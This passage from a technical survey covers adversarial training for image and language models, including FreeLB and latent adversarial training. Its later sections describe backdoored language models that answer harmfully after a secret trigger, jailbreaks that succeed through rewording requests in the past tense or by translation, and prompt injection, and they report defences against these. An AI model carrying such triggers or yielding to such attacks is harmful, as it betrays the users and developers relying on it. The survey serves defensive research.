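In the cow-and-camel example, a small perturbation leaves a strong background almost untouched. Adversarial training can also make a model use the background more, as Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, showed for linear regression. If a model predicts y by multiplying its inputs by weights w, the worst squared error within a norm ball is

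(|prediction error| + ε‖w‖)²

where the norm of w depends on the attack. For an ℓ1 attack it is the largest single weight, for ℓ2 the ordinary length, and for ℓ∞ the sum of the absolute weights.

When a core feature and a background feature are identical throughout training, a linear model can produce the same outputs with a weight of 1 on the core feature or ½ on each. An ℓ2 attack of size ε can shift the first model's output by ε but the second's by only 0.71ε, so adversarial training favours using both features. The difference is larger under an ℓ1 attack, where the shifts are ε and 0.5ε. Under an ℓ∞ attack, both outputs shift by ε, so using the background gives no advantage.

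If the background feature is three times as large, however, a weight of ⅓ on it is enough by itself, and an ℓ∞ attack moves the output by only ε/3. A large background feature is safer to rely on under attack because the attack changes it little relative to its size, but the model fails if the background later stops predicting y. The theory assumes that core and background features occupy separate inputs and that training data are unlimited.

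Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 ResNets that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet, ten with the ℓ2 norm and ten with the ℓ∞ norm. In one test, they measured how much accuracy dropped when objects were pasted onto random backgrounds instead of backgrounds from the same class. The drop was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. A ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 radius of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy on random backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

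The second test used Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In training, 95% of the birds were on the matching background. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds than ordinary networks did. This agrees with the theory, which predicts a consistent effect for ℓ2 and a conditional one for ℓ∞. But some wider ℓ∞ networks relied on backgrounds less than ordinary ones did, which the theory does not explain.

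Their third comparison is weaker. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in people's homes, with unusual backgrounds, angles and rotations. Adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on it than ordinary networks did. But the ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a radius of 5 scored only 56.1% on ImageNet, against 75.8% for the ordinary one, and lower accuracy may itself lead to a larger proportional loss. If a shift divided every network's odds of being right by four, the ordinary ResNet-50 would keep 58% of its accuracy and the robust one 43%, even if both used backgrounds in the same way.

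### Natural shifts of ImageNet

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used a technique meant to improve robustness. Using only ordinary models, they fitted a line that predicts accuracy on a shifted test set from accuracy on ImageNet. A model's effective robustness is how far its accuracy on the shifted set is above that line. Its relative robustness is how much more accurate it is on the shifted set than the same model without the technique. A useful technique should improve both, since a model can rise above the line just by losing more accuracy on ImageNet than on the shifted images.

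On ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, the line fitted almost perfectly. Robustness to norm-bounded attacks did not predict effective robustness on this test set (correlation −0.05), and robustness to corruptions predicted it only slightly better (0.24). The techniques also gave little or no benefit on ObjectNet. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data, but their gains were small.

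Adversarial training did better on two other kinds of shift. The first was small changes between neighbouring video frames, for which Taori and colleagues scored each model on its worst frame. Adversarially trained models were 6.7 and 4.9 points above the line on two video datasets. But the relative robustness of adversarially trained ResNet-50s averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points, so an ordinary ResNet-50 was still the better choice.

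The other was the change of style in ImageNet-R. One network trained with PGD was 22.7 points above the line and 5.7 points more accurate than its normally trained counterpart. A network trained with AdvProp reached 57.8%, the highest accuracy of any model without extra data. Adversarially trained networks rely less on texture and fine detail, which changes of style remove but new places and backgrounds leave intact.

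### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) theoretically analysed a linear classifier trained on data perturbed to fool another linear classifier, which had been trained on clean data. They found that ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on a spurious feature when it is only moderately correlated with the label. When the correlation is very strong, the perturbations still reduce this reliance if the core feature separates the classes more easily than the spurious one, but they can increase it if the spurious feature separates them more easily. The cow-and-camel formula also implies that a weaker correlation is easier to remove. Their experiments, including some with standard adversarial training, used synthetic data, so they don't show which case applies to photographs.

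Another approach replaces norm-bounded perturbations with changes that are meaningful to people. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) uses inputs altered to change the classifier's decision while still looking like plausible data. Training on them reduced reliance on spurious features without group labels. Extending the method to larger inputs remains future work.

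Newer benchmark scores don't strengthen the case for small input perturbations either. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists results on PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and DomainNet, with models chosen on the source domains. With a ResNet-50, ERM averaged 59.8% and the best method, SAGM, averaged 61.9%. SAGM looks for network weights at which small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and does not perturb the images. ERM with a small vision transformer also averaged 61.9%, so changing the network raised the average as much as the best training method did. Outside Colored MNIST, neither Wang and colleagues nor Xin and colleagues found an average gain of even half those 2.1 points from sample-wise perturbations.

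## Perturbing the embeddings and hidden layers of language models

Domain shifts also occur in text. A model trained on critics' one-line reviews may be applied to long reviews by amateurs, and one trained on transcripts of telephone calls may be applied to letters. The norm balls used for images don't apply directly to text, because a word can't be moved slightly towards another word in the way that a pixel value can be shifted by 8/255.

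### A norm ball around a sentence

A language model first replaces each word with an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that it learns during training. Embeddings can change by any amount, so *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) perturbed them instead of the words. The paper joined the embeddings of a whole text into one vector and limited the ℓ2 length of the total change to ε. It tested both ordinary adversarial training, with one step along the loss gradient, and virtual adversarial training (VAT).

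Training can weaken the effect of perturbations bounded by a fixed ε by enlarging the values being perturbed, as Goodfellow and colleagues had found in hidden layers. The embeddings were therefore normalised so that each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 over the words in the training texts.

Almost no point in the ball corresponds to a real sentence. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, each embedding had 256 dimensions, so after normalisation two randomly drawn words are typically √(2 × 256), or about 22.6, apart. A radius of 5 worked well, and it limited the total perturbation across a whole review, which averaged 239 words. Even if the whole perturbation went into one word, it would usually fall far short of the nearest unrelated word. An attacker can supply only real words, so Miyato and colleagues proposed the method only as a regulariser, not as a defence.

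Adversarial perturbation worked well as a regulariser. VAT, which also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews, reduced error on IMDB from 7.39% to 5.91%, or 370 fewer mistakes on the 25,000 test reviews. Every adversarial method beat every version with random noise. "Bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" after ordinary training and after training with noise, presumably because the two words fit the same places in a sentence, but not after adversarial training. These results are all for reviews from the training distribution.

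### FreeLB

By 2019 most researchers started from a large pre-trained model, such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa, and fine-tuned it on a particular task. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, designed a cheaper form of PGD for this stage. Its name is short for "free large-batch", and one training step goes as follows:

1. Add a small random perturbation to the embeddings of each text in the batch.
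2. Run the network forwards and backwards once. This gives the gradient of the loss with respect to both the weights and the perturbation.
3. Store the weight gradient. Move the perturbation a fixed distance along its own gradient, and project it back into the ball.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, such as three.
5. Update the weights once, using the average of the stored gradients.

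PGD throws away the weight gradients from its search and computes a new one at the end, so three-step PGD needs four passes through the network where FreeLB needs three. The weights also learn from several points at different distances from the text. (The last move in step 3 is wasted, because the weights never see the point it reaches.)

Fine-tuning often uses dropout, which switches off units at random. If different units are off on each pass, each update to the perturbation is computed for a slightly different network. Keeping the same units off throughout a training step raised accuracy on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 87.1% to 88.1%, compared with 85.6% for ordinary fine-tuning.

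FreeLB does not normalise the embeddings. Skipping normalisation is probably safer in short fine-tuning than in training from scratch, because the model has less time to inflate embeddings it has already learned.

On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, FreeLB raised BERT's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8. These gains on ordinary text are notable because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. They seem partly due to regularisation, which helps more when training data is scarce. RoBERTa's score rose by 3.6 points on a task with 8,500 training sentences and by 0.4 on one with 393,000 sentence pairs, though it rose by only 0.7 on another small task.

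Zhu and colleagues call their adversary strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can produce embeddings that no word has. This holds only for edits that move an embedding by at most ε, so the training does not cover word swaps that move it further.

FreeLB is still in use, but the amount of computation it needs is a drawback. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system for judging logical arguments that scored 57.53 with either FreeLB or a consistency penalty that needs less computation. The developers dropped FreeLB when they moved to a larger model.

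### BERT on unfamiliar kinds of text

Yi and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on perturbed embeddings and tested it on text from other sources. They computed each perturbation in three steps, with a radius of 1.0 under ℓ2 and 0.001 under ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ limit allows a larger total change than 0.001 suggests, because a text of 128 word pieces has 98,304 embedding values in BERT, and moving each by 0.001 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.31.

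The table gives the score on new text from the training source, then on text from the other source. The first four rows are from STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are, and the score is 100 times the correlation with the reference ratings. MSRvid and Images contain captions, and Headlines and MSRpar contain news. The other rows give accuracy in per cent. SST-2 consists of short expert film reviews. The last two rows are from MNLI, a larger test of whether one sentence follows from another.

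| Training source → other source | ERM | ℓ2 adversarial | ℓ∞ adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images → MSRvid | 98.38 / 89.52 | 97.81 / 90.61 | 96.39 / 90.09 |
| MSRvid → Images | 98.55 / 84.12 | 97.45 / 83.63 | 96.65 / 83.11 |
| Headlines → MSRpar | 97.59 / 62.07 | 96.73 / 64.48 | 95.75 / 67.67 |
| MSRpar → Headlines | 97.55 / 75.58 | 97.33 / 75.27 | 97.55 / 76.12 |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 93.57 / 90.06 | 93.57 / 91.50 | 93.92 / 91.32 |
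| IMDb → SST-2 | 94.36 / 87.00 | 94.88 / 88.53 | 94.68 / 88.07 |
| Telephone → letters | 83.01 / 82.45 | 83.16 / 83.76 | 82.90 / 84.07 |
| Telephone → face-to-face | 83.01 / 81.56 | 83.16 / 83.59 | 82.90 / 83.59 |

Scores on the other source rose in six of the eight tests with ℓ2 perturbations and in seven with ℓ∞. Most gains were between one and two points. Accuracy rose from 81.56% to 83.59% for a model trained on telephone transcripts and tested on face-to-face conversation.

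Yi and colleagues draw their conclusion from the gap between the in-domain and out-of-domain scores in each cell. This is sensible because adversarial training can improve a language model on all text, and subtracting the in-domain score removes that general benefit. For example, when models trained on IMDb were tested on SST-2, ℓ2 adversarial training raised accuracy by 1.53 points, but it also raised accuracy on IMDb itself by 0.52 points.

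The gap between in-domain and out-of-domain scores is misleading when the in-domain score falls. For the model trained on MSRvid and tested on Images, ℓ2 training lowered the score on Images from 84.12 to 83.63 and the score on MSRvid from 98.55 to 97.45. The gap shrank from 14.43 to 13.82 even though the model got worse on both sources. A model that guessed at random would have no gap. It is safer to require a higher score on the new domain as well as a smaller gap, much as Taori and colleagues did for image classifiers. The telephone results meet both conditions.

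These results are encouraging but fairly weak. The table doesn't report variation between runs, and the experiment has no control with random perturbations. Some of the tests also leave little room for improvement. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) examined 14 pairs of training and out-of-domain test sets on which a fine-tuned model had over 90% in-domain accuracy and did not break down out of domain. It concluded that more research on those pairs would teach little about OOD robustness.

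### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations of a hidden layer of a language model instead of the embeddings. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) hoped that this would protect models against failures that their developers had not thought to look for. They argued that later layers represent concepts more compactly than the input does, so a failure that only a rare input would trigger may be easy to trigger by perturbing the activations directly, without finding that input.

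Write a(x) for the activations at the chosen layer and r for the rest of the network. The objective is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(r(a(x) + δ), y) ]

Many of the perturbed activations could not arise from any real input. This is deliberate, so that the search isn't limited to failures that someone can write down. To keep the search away from wholly irrelevant activations, Casper and colleagues clipped each perturbed value to the range of the unperturbed values in the batch.

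They tried several layers, looking for high clean and robust performance, and chose layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier, layer 4 of 32 in the language model Llama 2, and the output of the last convolutional block in an image classifier. The word "unforeseen" is therefore somewhat too strong, because a developer couldn't measure robustness to a truly unknown failure when choosing a layer.

The radius, ε, is no easier to choose. Activations at different positions in a network have different ranges, and the researchers say they know of no principled way to set ε. Rescaling the distance for each unit made no clear difference. Recent settings vary widely. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used a radius of 6.0 and 16 steps at the embeddings and three later layers, while *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) used a radius of 2.0 and eight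 steps at four layers. Because the models differ, these numbers do not show which perturbation is stronger.

### Tests on held-out failures

Casper and colleagues tested models against types of attack absent from training and against trojans, also called backdoors, in which a planted trigger sets off a chosen response. After planting trojans, they fine-tuned each model on clean data with random latent perturbations, adversarial perturbations of the input or embeddings, or adversarial latent perturbations. They varied ε and saved many versions of each model, then compared the best trade-offs between clean performance and robustness.

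The clearest success was on images. Latent perturbations improved the area under the trade-off curve by 68% more than pixel perturbations did against 18 held-out types of attack on an ImageNet classifier. The improvement was also 68% larger for trojans triggered by a pasted patch, but only 1.5% larger for those triggered by a natural feature of the picture. Most models trained on pixel perturbations became less robust to the held-out attacks. Random latent perturbations of the same size did worse than adversarial ones.

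Gains were much smaller on text. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, latent perturbations beat embedding perturbations by 1.1% on attacks written by people and 1.0% on trojans. With Llama 2, latent perturbations removed trojans better with one fine-tuning dataset and embedding perturbations did better with the other, although the trojans were the same. With some settings, each of the three methods made a trojan harder to remove, and a developer who didn't know about the trojan could not have told which settings those were.

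### Aiming at a known behaviour

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave up part of the original aim to get stronger results. Their adversary searches for activations that make a specific bad answer likely, such as compliance with a harmful request, rather than only raising the loss on the correct answer. The model is then trained to refuse anyway. The developer must know the unwanted behaviour, but not the input that triggers it. The adversary perturbs four evenly spaced layers, each with its own ℓ2 bound, and only at the positions of the prompt.

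The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Attack success is the average over six ways of eliciting harmful answers, from plain requests to automatically optimised prompts. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training | Attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.6% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 6.0% | 63.9% |
| Refusal training with embedding and latent perturbations | 1.8% | 61.3% |

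The perturbations reduced the number of attacks that still succeeded after refusal training by over two thirds. None of the optimised prompts was in the training data, so this shows generalisation to new forms of attack, but not to new kinds of harm. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of latent perturbations from that of embedding perturbations.

The results were more striking for backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had trained to answer harmfully after a secret trigger, and fine-tuned them without using the trigger. All five improved greatly when the fine-tuning included latent perturbations. For one of them, a separate scoring model rated the answers to triggered prompts at −8.7 after ordinary preference training and +2.7 after the same training with latent perturbations.

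Removing knowledge was harder. The researchers trained models to forget hazardous material in biology and computer security, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of that material. This restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance in models trained without latent perturbations and 59.9% in those trained with them, so both kinds of model evidently still contained the knowledge.

### The cost to ordinary performance

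*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) later compared the latent-adversarially trained models with the originals on several benchmarks. It found much larger losses on some of them than the 2.5-point drop on MMLU, which had seemed small relative to the fall in attack success. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and the last row is a score on harmless requests.

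| Benchmark | Llama 3 | Llama 3, latent adversarial | Llama 2 | Llama 2, latent adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.0% | 61.3% | 46.4% | 43.8% |
| GSM8K | 75.4% | 45.8% | 24.4% | 7.7% |
| Harmless requests | 99% | 92% | 78% | 13% |

MMLU scores barely reflect the damage. MMLU requires only choosing a letter, whereas a mathematics problem requires several correct steps in a row. The Llama 3 model lost 30 points on GSM8K even though its training included a KL penalty for departing from the original model on ordinary conversations. Those conversations may not use the mathematical skills that got worse.

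The collapse on harmless requests is harder to interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that their Llama 2 model complied with 96% of benign requests, so differences in the prompts or the test probably explain some of the collapse. Le and colleagues were also promoting a competing method. The latent-adversarially trained model refused 99.6% of harmless requests written to look dangerous, but the refusal rate with their own method was hardly better, at 97.3%.

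That method applies latent perturbations to 66 statements about personality, such as whether the model chooses its words with care, none of which mention harmful requests. On Llama 3, it kept the GSM8K score at 73.7%. Across six sets of harmful requests, none of them used in training, the average rate of misclassified responses fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. This is closer to the original hope of covering unforeseen failures. But the researchers did not train a model on the same statements without perturbations, so the statements alone may explain the improvement. On Llama 2 the benefit was small, with the success rate of one optimised attack falling from 40% to 34%.

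### Real words and rewordings in 2026

Perturbing embeddings remains popular for safety training because searching for harmful text directly is slow. Until recently, there was no theory of why it should help against attacks made of real words. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) proved a bound on the error under attack of a simplified transformer, without the usual nonlinearities, that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. The bound falls as the embedding radius grows. It also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. If some are very large, a modest change in the input can move the embedding by more than ε, much the same problem that normalisation addressed in 2016. Penalising unequal singular values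 gave a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness on six real language models.

The theory doesn't cover a change of domain. Adversarially trained models that resist elaborate optimised prompts can still fail when someone puts a request in the past tense or translates it. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, trace this to two separate errors. Perturbations reduce the worst-case loss near each training prompt, but they don't help in regions of ordinary language that contain no training prompts. Hu and colleagues filled some of those regions with 1,600 prompts from a text generator and perturbed their embeddings too. The resulting models were considerably more robust than models trained with perturbations around a fixed dataset. Hu and colleagues also dropped the limit on the perturbations' radius and limited the search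 only by its number of steps.

Other work has gone back to using real text. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a method that adds some text attacks to the embedding perturbations and uses similar compute. *SecPO* (2026) tests six versions of embedding perturbation on Llama 3.1 as a defence against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document hijack a model that reads it. Injections succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of injected texts without perturbations. The rest of the paper's experiments use text attacks.
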